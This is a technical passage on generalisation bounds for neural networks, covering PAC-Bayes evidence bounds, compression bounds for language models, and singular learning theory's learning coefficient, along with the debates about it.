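where f is a function drawn from ρ̄ and ρ(·|f) is the distribution over the weight settings that compute it. The last term is never negative, so the divergence between functions never exceeds the divergence between parameters. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove the same inequality from Jensen's inequality. For example, take four equally likely weight settings, of which two compute one function and two compute another. A posterior with all its probability on one setting has a parameter divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, but a function divergence of only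 ln 2, or 0.69. The difference is the cost of naming one of two equivalent settings.

For the exact Bayesian posterior the extra term is zero, because the likelihood depends only on the function and so doesn't change the relative weights of parameter settings that compute the same function. The divergence is therefore −ln P(S) whether it is computed over functions or parameters. Computing it over functions does remove the excess that appears when the exact posterior is replaced with a Gaussian around one trained solution, as Dziugaite and Roy did.

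This excess can be large. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, and a layer of 1,024 units has 1024! orderings. A posterior restricted to one ordering can have a divergence up to ln(1024!), or 6,078 nats, larger than one spread over all of them. With 10,000 images, 6,078 nats alone would put the limit at 46%. Solutions also form connected regions with complicated shapes, and a Gaussian around one solution covers only a small part of such a region.

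### Estimating the evidence

A probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting how many fit the training data. Valle-Pérez and Louis instead used the fact that a very wide network with random weights behaves like a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any set of images are approximately jointly normal. They estimated the covariances by running random networks on the training images and averaging products of the activations in the last hidden layer. The number of networks was a tenth of the number of images.

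A network's label is the sign of its output, so P(S) is the probability that n correlated normal variables all have the right signs. If the outputs for two images have correlation 0.9, the probability that both are positive is 0.43, and the probability that the first is positive and the second negative is 0.07. If the outputs are uncorrelated, both probabilities are 0.25. The evidence is therefore high when images that the architecture treats as similar have the same label.

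No such formula exists for thousands of images, so Valle-Pérez and Louis used expectation propagation, which replaces the sign constraints with normal approximations. The calculation time grows with the cube of n, which limits the method to about 100,000 images in practice. The theorem is rigorous for exact Bayesian inference, but the result is only an estimate of the bound because there is no guarantee on the errors from assuming infinite width or from expectation propagation.

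### Why the limit follows the learning curve

By the chain rule, the free energy −ln P(S) is the sum of −ln(1−p_i), where p_i is the share of the posterior, after i−1 examples, that mislabels example i. When p_i is small, each term is close to p_i, so the free energy is roughly the sum of the error rates along the learning curve.

In experiments, the test error of neural networks often falls as b·n^(−α), with an exponent α between 0 and 1 that depends mainly on the data set. The sum of these errors is about b·n^(1−α)/(1−α). Dividing by n gives, for large samples,

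limit ≈ error / (1−α).

The limit is twice the error when α = 0.5 and 1.25 times the error when α = 0.2. In the worked example, 1,000 nats and α = 0.5 would correspond to an actual error of 5%. The bound is tighter for slow learners because their average error over the learning curve is closer to their final error.

Valle-Pérez and Louis describe the bound as asymptotically optimal up to a constant, since it falls at the same rate as the error. The constant can be larger than 1/(1−α), because −ln(1−p) exceeds p, where p is the probability that the posterior mislabels a given new image. If p is 9% for every image, the average of −ln(1−p) is 0.094 nats. If p is 90% for a tenth of the images and zero for the rest, the error rate is still 9%, but the average is 0.23 nats. The factor 1/(1−α) therefore requires the variance of p to become negligible compared with its mean, which Valle-Pérez and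 Louis consider plausible but do not prove for networks.

### Nineteen architectures and five data sets

They tested the bound in over 1,000 experiments. The 19 architectures ranged from small fully connected networks to ResNets and DenseNets, which are image classifiers with dozens of layers or more. The data sets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, and two other collections of handwritten characters, EMNIST and KMNIST. They merged the classes in each data set into two groups and trained every network until it made no training errors.

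With 10,000 training images, the bound rose with the share of wrong labels and ranked the data sets correctly. When the number of images varied, the exponents of the learning curves clustered by data set and correlated with the bound's exponents, although the absolute values differed somewhat, probably because of expectation propagation. For a fully connected network on EMNIST, the bound also reproduced an unusually fast drop in error between 4,000 and 15,000 images. Most other architectures showed no such detailed agreement.

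On 1,000 images from KMNIST, the bound also correctly ranked convolutional networks with average pooling ahead of those with max pooling, and both ahead of those without pooling. Among the larger networks, trained on 15,000 images, the bound correlated with the test error. But the differences in error were small, and Valle-Pérez and Louis could not tell whether the remaining scatter came from the approximations or from the theory.

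Lotfi and colleagues found that higher estimated evidence often went with lower accuracy, which seems to conflict with this. But their result depended on the width of the prior, which matters much less when only the sign of the output counts. In a fully connected ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a positive constant changes the size of the output but not its sign, so P(S) is exactly the same for every prior width. The Gaussian-process estimate also averages over all solutions, whereas the Laplace approximation covers a single peak.

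### Whether training resembles drawing from the posterior

The theorem applies to networks drawn from the Bayesian posterior, but in practice people train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on small batches of data. Valle-Pérez and Louis rely on 2020 experiments in which Chris Mingard and colleagues compared how often SGD finds particular functions with those functions' posterior probabilities. The two agreed fairly closely.

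The bound does not require training to match the posterior closely. Suppose training never produces any function more than R times as often as sampling from the posterior does. The chance that training produces a network that violates the limit is then at most R·γ, so replacing γ with γ/R restores the original confidence and adds ln R to the numerator. Even with R = e¹⁰⁰, the limit in the worked example rises only from 9.7% to 10.6%.

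Nobody has proved such an R for ordinary training, and some training procedures would violate any reasonable R. For example, a network trained on the correct training set plus many extra images with wrong labels could fit the original training set perfectly and still predict badly. Such a network would belong to the small part of the posterior that the theorem excludes.

Valle-Pérez and Louis also take the bound's success as evidence that training resembles posterior sampling. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of probabilities. Test error depends mostly on the data set, so two training methods could tend to find quite different functions and still have similar error rates.

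### Measures computed from trained weights

In *Position* (Shuofeng Zhang and Louis, October 2025, revised 2026), the measures that change with the optimiser depend on a network's final weights. One is the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. On small samples of Fashion-MNIST, a 50-layer ResNet had a path norm of around 100,000 after training by SGD with momentum, but around 0.1 with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, at the same learning rate. Reducing Adam's learning rate to a tenth brought the path norm back to 100,000 or more, and the test error hardly changed.

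Zhang and Louis also compared pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. Within a pair, the path norm typically differed by a factor of almost three, and a standard PAC-Bayes measure by a factor of about 1.7. In networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant can leave the function unchanged. They prove that for such networks an exponentially growing learning rate, with a suitable schedule for shrinking the weights, produces the same function at every step as a fixed learning rate. The weights become far larger in one run than in the other, so a measure that depends on their size can differ by many orders of magnitude between networks that make identical predictions.

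Stability across training runs is weak evidence that a measure predicts test error. The number of parameters is the same in every run, yet it is a poor guide to test error. The evidence bound is stable because its calculation does not use the trained weights. A better test is whether the bound changes when the data change. The standard PAC-Bayes measure had almost the same values on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although their test errors were clearly different.

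Zhang and Louis tested this further by shuffling the pixels of MNIST images. The ranges in the table cover different optimisers and stopping rules.

| Network | Pixels | Test error | Evidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Same shuffle for every image | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Independent shuffles | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
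| ResNet-50 | Same shuffle for every image | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Independent shuffles | 44–46% | 50.4% |

A fully connected network treats all pixels alike, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way does not affect it. A ResNet relies on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which the shuffle breaks up. The bound reflects this difference, but it is loose, at about three to seven times the test error when the images are learnable.

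Zhang and Louis acknowledge several limits. The evidence bound cannot help choose an optimiser or a learning rate. In the Gaussian-process approximation, the architecture fixes which images count as similar before training starts. Real networks also learn new features from the data, which on some tasks changes how fast the error falls. Heavy data augmentation could also make the prior unsuitable. They recommend the bound as a reference for testing other measures, and suggest repeating the tests wherever feature learning is important.

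### Code length in place of evidence

Compression bounds replace the evidence with the number of bits needed to store a network. In a prefix-free code, where no codeword is the beginning of another, the values 2^(−length) sum to at most one, so they can serve as prior probabilities. A network encoded in B bits then has a KL term of B·ln 2 nats, and the simple budget bound from the start of PAC-Bayes theory applies.

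Singling out one network that fits the data takes at least −ln P(S) nats under the same prior, as with the surviving rules, so the evidence is the better quantity in this respect. But we can compute a code length for a large network in practice, and the resulting bound holds for that network however it was trained.

A million weights at 32 bits each amount to 22 million nats. With the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the budget bound would allow the test error to exceed the training error by more than 300 percentage points. This gap would shrink to 17 points only if the network fit into 100,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per weight. Researchers achieve such compression, for instance, by restricting training to a few thousand directions in weight space and rounding the result.

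*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts the progress on ImageNet. Early compression bounds were non-vacuous but very loose. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi, the first author of the critique of the evidence, and other colleagues obtained an upper bound of 40.9% on the error for a network called MobileViT, far below the 99.9% error of guessing among 1,000 classes. The 2025 paper objects that such bounds require compressing the model first, so they do not cover the network that people want to use.

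Zhang and Louis raise another objection. When they applied the 2022 method to growing training sets, the KL term stayed almost flat and was similar for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the compressed network's training error was large and rose towards its test error. Most of the bound therefore came from the compressed network's errors, and very little from a complexity term that responds to the data. The guarantee still holds, but the bound does little to explain why the original network, which may have no training errors, predicts well.

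### Language models

Language models are harder to bound because log loss has no upper limit and the successive words of a text are not independent. One can treat whole documents as the independent observations, but a modern language model has hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), document-level bounds require compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degrades it.

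Newer bounds count tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model predicts one at a time. They hold every context in the training text fixed and bound the expected loss when each next token is redrawn from the source. This avoids assuming that tokens are independent, but it does not directly bound the loss on new documents, whose contexts would differ. Finzi and colleagues cap the log loss by mixing a small uniform probability into the model's predictions.

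Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, b the number of bits per parameter and V the size of the vocabulary. The complexity per token is C = (N/D)·b·ln 2, plus a negligible confidence term, and the bound is

expected loss ≤ training loss + C·ln V + (v + √2)·√C + rounding loss,

where v measures the spread of the losses and the rounding loss is the increase in training loss from storing each weight in b bits. The most efficient use of a computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For such a model with V = 50,000, b = 3, and v and the rounding loss both around 0.1, Finzi and colleagues estimate that the limit is about 1.8 nats above the training loss, which is itself around 2. Uniform guessing would have a loss of 10.8 nats, so the bound is not vacuous, but it is almost twice the training loss.

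They studied Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at this ratio of tokens to parameters. The bounds improved for larger models because their losses were less spread out and rounding raised their loss less. But if b stays fixed, so does C, and therefore the largest term in the bound, C·ln V, does not shrink with scale.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, reduced the code length by storing information about the training process instead of the weights. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained model, the student, and the same source of pseudorandom numbers. The sender also has a teacher, a model trained on real data. The scheme repeats three steps:

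1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. The receiver can reproduce any item on the list.
2. The sender selects a candidate by a rule that makes the selected batch look like a random draw from the teacher, and transmits its number.
3. Both sides train their copies of the student on that batch.

The number takes about KL(Q‖P) to transmit, plus a small overhead, where P is the student's distribution and Q is the teacher's. When the two models agree, the message takes almost no bits. By contrast, the code that transmits each real observation using predictions from the earlier ones must also encode all the randomness in the data. In tests with 100 million parameters, the new scheme needed 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than that code.

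For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the total came to roughly one bit per parameter. With the illustrative values above and no rounding loss, the limit is 2.06 nats above the training loss for a four-bit code and 0.66 nats above it for a one-bit code. In their experiments, Qiu and colleagues obtained lower limits than a four-bit code would give even without rounding loss. They report the best guarantees so far for language models with a billion parameters.

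The number of bits per parameter also fell as models grew, except among the smallest ones. If this trend continues, the gap between the limit and the training loss will go to zero. At a fixed loss, larger models and larger ensembles had shorter total codes. This fits the earlier calculation for linear regression, in which the number of parameters had no effect of its own on the KL divergence.

The guarantee covers the student, not the teacher, and the student learns only from text that the teacher helped to select. Qiu and colleagues do not transmit the large models, because the encoding time grows exponentially with the divergence. Instead, they compute the code length by sampling from the teacher directly. The code keeps growing throughout training, even if the model forgets some of what it learned. When they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after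 about one pass and then rose. Some of that rise may occur because the code still includes information the model has forgotten.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies compression to a later stage of training, in which a language model is rewarded for answers that a program can check. It encodes only the change from the pre-trained weights, which takes far fewer bits than encoding the whole model. The pre-trained model can be part of the prior as long as it does not depend on the tasks used for the bound, so the guarantee would not hold if those tasks were in the pre-training text.

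## 2009–2026: flat directions and a smaller complexity term

Schwarz derived his penalty of ½ ln n per parameter for models in which enough data will determine every parameter. In many neural networks, no amount of data can do this. A ReLU unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling all the weights into the unit, including its bias, and halving the weights out of it changes no prediction. Varying the factor gives a curve of equally good settings for each such unit. If the network has more units than the task requires, the best settings form surfaces of much higher dimension.

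Statisticians call such models singular. A regular model has one best setting, and the loss curves upwards from it in every direction. At a best setting of a singular model, the loss has no curvature in some directions, so the determinant of its Hessian H is zero and the term ½ ln det H in the Laplace approximation is minus infinity. Sumio Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) gives the formula that replaces Schwarz's for singular models.

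### How much of the prior predicts almost perfectly

The smallest example has two weights. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁·w₂·x plus normal noise of variance 1, like a network with one input and one linear hidden unit. Suppose also that y is unrelated to x, and that x² averages 2. The excess test loss, meaning the test loss minus the lowest the model can achieve, is then w₁²w₂². It is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form two crossing lines.

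The free energy depends on how much of the prior lies close to this cross. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of an excess loss of at most ε. With both weights uniform between −1 and 1,

V(ε) = √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

For a regular model with excess loss w₁² + w₂², the same prior gives V(ε) = πε/4. At ε = 0.0001, 5.6% of the prior mass has excess loss of at most ε in the singular model, compared with 0.008% in the regular one.

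Cullen and colleagues give the general pattern. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2 and m = 1. The cross has λ = ½ and m = 2, although d/2 is 1.

After n observations, the data have ruled out most settings whose excess loss is well above 1/n. The share of the prior that survives is therefore about V(1/n), and minus its logarithm gives the complexity term in Watanabe's formula:

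F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n + O(1).

Here w₀ is a setting with the lowest test loss, and O(1) is a random remainder that does not grow with n. In a regular model the formula reduces to Schwarz's. Watanabe also proved that λ is at most d/2, so the penalty in a singular model grows no faster than in a regular one.

The table shows the complexity part of the free energy for the two examples, in nats, with the excess training loss replaced by its expected value.

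| Observations | Singular, w₁²w₂² | Regular, w₁² + w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.23 | 4.85 |
| 10,000 | 3.01 | 9.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.96 | 14.06 |

When the excess loss is a product of powers of the weights, the exponents and the prior determine λ, by a rule that Wang and Yang give in an appendix. If the excess loss contains the factor w_j^(2k) and the prior density behaves like |w_j|^h near zero, then w_j has the ratio (h+1)/(2k). The smallest ratio is λ, and m is the number of weights that have it. In w₁²w₂², both weights have the ratio ½, so λ = ½ and m = 2.

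Most losses are not products, but a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that a change of variables can turn them into products near any best setting. Wang and Yang illustrate this with (x² + y²)z². Substituting y = x·u gives x²z²(1 + u²), where the last factor is never zero and so doesn't affect λ or m. The substitution also multiplies volumes by |x|, so x has h = 1 and a ratio of 1. The ratio for z is ½. This three-parameter model therefore has λ = ½ and m = 1.

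λ can differ between parameter values in the same model. Suppose a single parameter has two best values, and the excess loss grows as the square of the distance from the first and as the fourth power of the distance from the second. Then λ is ½ at the first value and ¼ at the second, where the loss is flatter. With a uniform prior, after 10,000 observations the posterior probability near the second value is about 10 times that near the first, and this ratio grows as the fourth root of the number of observations.

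### When the formula holds

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) lists the conditions. The parameters must lie in a closed and bounded region, the log loss must be an analytic function of them, and the prior density must be smooth and positive. The model may be wrong, but then the excess loss on a single observation must also have a mean square at most proportional to its mean.

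This condition fails if two best settings make different predictions. Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only biases of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. The settings 0.3 and 0.7 tie for the lowest test loss. But after 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which separates the two total training losses by about 85 nats. The free energy depends almost entirely on the setting that fits the tosses better, so a formula based on the other setting is off by far more than ln n.

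### Test loss and the prior

By the chain rule, the next observation raises the expected free energy by G_n, the expected test loss of the averaged prediction. The first term of Watanabe's formula rises by L(w₀) on average, and λ ln n rises by about λ/n. This suggests

G_n ≈ L(w₀) + λ/n.

A bounded remainder could still fluctuate from one n to the next, so the result needs a separate proof, which Watanabe gives. The free energy per sample exceeds L(w₀) by about λ ln n/n on average, which at 10,000 observations is about nine times the excess loss.

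The evidence bound applies to single settings drawn from the posterior. Their average loss, called the Gibbs loss, has an excess of about (λ+ν)/n, which is larger than that of the averaged prediction. Watanabe calls ν the singular fluctuation, and it measures how much the loss on the training observations varies across settings in the posterior. In a regular model that contains the truth, λ and ν are both d/2, so the Gibbs loss has twice the excess of the averaged prediction.

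The prior's density near the best settings affects only the remainder. For regular models, Troiani and Murfet quote a version of the formula whose remainder contains ln(1/π(w₀)). With a normal prior, this includes Kakade and Ng's distance term, which was 500 nats in the example with ten parameters far from the prior's centre. In that example, λ ln n is only 35 nats at a thousand observations and would not reach 500 until n passed e¹⁰⁰, so the distance term can be nearly all of the penalty in practice, despite being part of the remainder.

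A singular model has many best settings, and the prior's mass near all of them counts, so the remainder can be small even if most of them are far from the prior's centre. But a wide prior still raises the free energy. In the cross example, letting the weights range from −10 to 10 raises the complexity at 10,000 observations from 3.0 to 7.0 nats, while λ stays at ½, so λ alone is not enough to compare two models at a fixed sample size.

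### A bound at finite sample sizes

Watanabe's formula has a remainder of unstated size, so it gives no guarantee at any particular n. In April 2026 Wang and Yang combined the learning coefficient with a PAC-Bayes argument to get a bound that holds with high probability at every n.

Write D(w) for the loss of w on one new observation minus the loss of w₀ on it, and Δ(w) for the mean of D(w), which is the excess test loss. Wang and Yang assume that there are constants v and b such that, for every w and every t between −1/(2b) and 1/(2b),

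ln E exp( t·(D − Δ) ) ≤ t²·v·Δ/2.

The right-hand side shrinks with the excess loss, so it doesn't leave a permanent gap as the fixed s² in the 2016 bound does. Wang and Yang verify the condition for squared loss, with v = 32B² + 4σ², when the predictions stay within ±B and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². They also verify it for logistic loss near the true function if neither label is ever nearly certain.

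Their Theorem 5 concerns the Gibbs posterior ρ with an inverse temperature β below both 2/v and 1/(2b). With probability at least 1−δ,

E_ρ Δ ≤ 2/((1−βv/2)·βn) · [ −ln E_π exp(−(1+βv/2)·βn·Δ/2) + ln(2/δ) ].

The first term in the bracket is a free energy with the excess test loss in place of the training loss. It contains no data, so one can apply the volume calculation to it directly. The bracket is then at most

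λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀,

where C₀ depends on the prior, v and β but not on n.

An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound for the Gibbs posterior has the training loss inside the logarithm. Wang and Yang replace it with the test loss by using the moment condition in both directions:

1. The condition for negative t limits how far the training data can flatter a setting. With Δ_n for the excess training loss, the usual proof gives (1−βv/2)·βn·E_ρ Δ ≤ βn·E_ρ Δ_n + KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ).
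2. The Gibbs posterior minimises the right-hand side, so the inequality stays true if any other distribution ρ′ replaces ρ there.
3. The condition for positive t limits how far the training data can make a setting look worse than it is. This gives βn·E_ρ′ Δ_n ≤ (1+βv/2)·βn·E_ρ′ Δ + KL(ρ′‖π) + ln(2/δ).
4. Combining the two inequalities removes the training loss. The best ρ′ is proportional to π·exp(−(1+βv/2)·βn·Δ/2), and the variational identity turns what remains into the logarithm in the theorem.

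Nobody could compute this ρ′, because it depends on the unknown test loss, but it appears only in the proof.

The proof can be tightened slightly. Since ρ′ doesn't depend on the data, step 3 needs no change of measure, and Jensen's and Markov's inequalities give the same bound without the KL(ρ′‖π) term. This leaves only one KL term in step 4, which halves the coefficient of λ ln n.

Even so, the coefficient is well above Watanabe's. The factor in front of the bracket is smallest at β = 1/v, where it is 4v/n. With log loss and a model that contains the truth, the variance of D near w₀ is about twice its mean, so v is at least 2. The leading term of the published bound is therefore at least 8λ ln n/n. At a million observations, this is about 110 times the λ/n that Watanabe's theory gives for the ordinary posterior. Because v is at least 2, β must also be below 1, so the theorem covers only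 tempered posteriors, not the ordinary one.

The result shows how fast the excess loss must fall, but like Kakade and Ng's guarantee, it does not give the learner a certificate. It also contains v and λ, which depend on the source.

### A matrix with a hundred rows

Wang and Yang work out λ for matrix completion, the problem of recovering a table from noisy readings of some of its entries. Recommender systems face it when they predict how each user would rate each item. The learner writes the d₁×d₂ table as a product of a d₁×H matrix and an H×d₂ matrix, with H larger than the true rank r. If H is at most d₁ − d₂ + r,

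λ = (H·d₂ − H·r + d₁·r)/2, with m = 1.

With 100 users, 5 items, H = 4 and a true rank of 1, λ = (20 − 4 + 100)/2 = 58, compared with 210, half the 420 parameters in the two matrices.

The number 58 has two parts. A 100×5 matrix of rank 1 has 104 free parameters, which contribute 52. The learner's other three factors should contribute nothing to the table, and setting 12 weights in the small matrix to zero achieves this while adding the least to the total, 6. Once those weights are zero, 297 weights in the large matrix have no effect and can take any value.

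The reduction depends on the truth being simple. If the true rank is 3, λ rises to 154, while the coefficient of ln n in Schwarz's formula stays at 210. Because λ depends on the true rank, a statistician who doesn't know the rank doesn't know λ.

The constants cancel the practical benefit. In the final version of the bound, the first part of the constant is

9·(H−r+2)²·(d₁+d₂−r)·ln(2r·d₁d₂),

which is about 162,000 nats in this example. At a million observations, λ ln n is 801 nats, and the saving from using 58 instead of 210 is 2,100. The constant outweighs that saving until ln n passes 1,000.

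The result is no better for squared error. Suppose the entries lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has variance 1, so v = 36 and the best factor in front of the bracket is 144/n. With a million readings, the constant alone makes the upper bound on the mean squared error about 23, although the error cannot exceed 4. The term with λ ln n would add only 0.12. A million readings provide 2,000 for each entry, and averaging those would give a mean squared error of 0.0005.

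Most of this looseness comes from estimating the integral through a long chain of coordinate changes, each restricted to a small box. The integral in Theorem 5 may be far smaller than the estimate. The prior also enters through a term −ln φ₀, where φ₀ is the lowest density that the prior gives to any setting. Making a uniform prior ten times wider in all 420 directions raises this term by 967 nats, and even weights that have no effect contribute to the increase.

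### Networks larger than the truth

For ReLU networks, Wang and Yang use an upper bound on λ that Shuya Nagayasu and Watanabe derived in 2023. If the data come from a small network plus noise, and the learner's network is at least as deep and wide, then λ is at most half the number of weights and biases in the smallest network that computes the true function.

A true network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has 61 parameters. A learner modelling it with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each has just over a million. Half the learner's parameter count is about 506,500, but λ is at most 30.5. At a million observations, the penalty λ ln n is at most 421 nats, compared with seven million under Schwarz's formula.

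The theorem's constant doesn't depend on n, but it is otherwise unspecified and can depend on the size of the learner's network. One way for the large network to match the small one is for its 1,990 spare units to output zero on every input. If a random unit has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so, this configuration adds about 9,200 nats to the free energy, more than twenty times the leading term. Other configurations may add less, but the result doesn't show that enlarging a network adds little to the free energy at realistic sample sizes.

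The assumption that a small network generates the data is harder to defend. No one expects a network with 61 parameters, or of any other fixed size, to reproduce the source of natural images exactly. If the best setting uses every unit, λ can be close to half the parameter count. Cullen and colleagues show this for networks that square the input to each hidden unit. For addition modulo 97 with 100 hidden units, a generic solution that uses every unit has λ = 14,500, compared with 14,550 for half the parameter count. The difference comes only from one rescaling per unit.

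With finite data, however, the posterior may not have reached the best setting. Suppose one region of parameter space has λ = 300 and contains the best setting, while another has λ = 30 and an excess loss of 0.001 nats per observation. Ignoring constants, their free energies after n observations differ by 270 ln n − 0.001n, so the simpler region has the lower free energy until n reaches about four million. At n = 100,000, its complexity and excess loss add up to 445 nats, while Watanabe's formula gives 3,454 because it uses the λ of the best setting. In this example the formula is correct in the limit but greatly overstates the free energy at realistic sample sizes.

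### What "generalisation" means in the theory

Watanabe calls the excess loss of the averaged prediction the Bayes generalisation error. People who train networks usually take generalisation to mean the test error of a single network found by gradient descent. Participants in AI alignment research forums argued at length about whether λ/n gives any information about that error.

Carroll's *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* argued that the free energy formula explains how singular models can generalise well, since the posterior prefers regions with low λ, which have low Bayes generalisation error. Readers objected that this showed nothing about the solutions that training finds, though Carroll had described the relation to gradient descent as an open question.

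*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) criticised the use of the infinite-data limit, because classical theory already guarantees that any well-behaved learner generalises in that limit. Generalisation is puzzling only when the data are few compared with what the learner can express, and then it depends on which of the many functions that fit the data the learner prefers. Skalse argued that λ doesn't identify the simple functions, and gave the example of a learner that represents polynomials of degree four with 15 parameters, arranged so that λ would favour an implausible curve.

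Suppose a curve has one unknown coefficient a, and the excess loss is the squared error in a. If the parameter is a itself, λ is ½ whatever the true value. If the learner writes a as w³, λ falls to 1/6 when the true value is 0. If it writes a as 1 + w³, λ falls to 1/6 when the true value is 1 instead. A uniform prior on w is then a prior on a with infinite density at 1. The low λ reflects a preference built into the parametrisation, and the theory doesn't require that preference to be sensible. Skalse called the resulting guarantee "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because the learner generalises well only relative to its own implicit prior.

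In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the main respondent was unsure which curve had the lower λ in the polynomial example, but agreed that such parametrisations exist. The respondent separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalise at all, given that Schwarz's formula penalises it so heavily. Singular learning theory comes close to answering this, though doubts remain about the infinite-data limit, the technical conditions and gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. The respondent conceded that the theory doesn't explain this, and that some readers had concluded it did.

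The respondent still thought the theory had reduced the second question to the more definite question of why networks trained on natural data have a low λ and a low singular fluctuation. Skalse accepted that this reduction was not trivial, but expected more from studying directly how parameters map to functions. Carroll replied that the polynomial example was pathological and that λ probably tracks simplicity in practice. Skalse believed this too for neural networks, but said that deriving it would take further assumptions. By then they disagreed mainly about which research was more promising.

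In a relayed comment, Patrick Foré of the University of Amsterdam objects to the claim that the theory ignores the map from parameters to predictions. The value of λ depends on that map, the prior and the source, so an odd parametrisation can produce an odd preference. Foré regards λ/n as a real result about generalisation in Bayesian learning, but suggests that the deep learning community is interested in something else.

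Skalse's comparison with classical theory understates one difference. Unlike the classical limits, the excess λ/n can be small even with far fewer samples than parameters, if λ is small and the remainder is under control. Wang and Yang address that remainder, but with their constants the theory is still far from giving a useful number.

Troiani and Murfet have since connected λ to the length of computer programs, the notion of simplicity that Skalse had offered as a formal stand-in for plausibility. They consider a universal computer that reads random bits, and let M be the probability that its output begins with the observed data. For a broad class of computable models, they construct one program that draws a parameter setting from the prior, a few digits at a time, and generates an observation after each refinement. The rounding changes the log probability of the tth observation by at most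 1/t², so over any number of observations the total error stays below 1.65 nats. It follows that

−ln M ≤ F_n + 1.65 + (program length in bits)·ln 2.

Data that a singular model explains with a small λ are therefore also probable under M, up to a constant that accounts for describing the model. The inequality doesn't hold in reverse, because a function with a very short program can still have a large λ in a given network. Skalse's objection therefore still applies.

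*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises another problem with the limit, which is that the asymptotic formula's error at finite sample sizes could be enormous in a network with many parameters. The formula also requires the flat directions to be exactly flat. If a learner writes a coefficient as w³ and its true value is 0.001 instead of 0, λ is 1/2. But with fewer than about a million observations, 0.001 is hard to distinguish from 0 and the free energy grows as if λ were 1/6, so an approximately flat direction can matter more than the exact λ.

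The gap between gradient descent and the posterior has narrowed somewhat, because there is now a theoretical argument as well as experiments comparing the two directly. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) models the late stages of stochastic gradient descent as diffusion through a porous material. It finds that under reasonable training settings, the local steady state, if there is one, is effectively a tempered posterior, adjusted for which parameter values training can reach. Wang and Yang's theorem also concerns tempered posteriors, but over the whole parameter space and without this adjustment, so the two results don't yet combine into a guarantee for trained networks.

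Training can also stay outside the region with the highest posterior probability. Cullen and colleagues study grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and starts to predict well only after much further training. In their account, the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, but the generalising one has the lower learning coefficient λ. The coefficient indicates which solution has the higher posterior probability, but how long gradient descent takes to reach that solution depends on the training dynamics.
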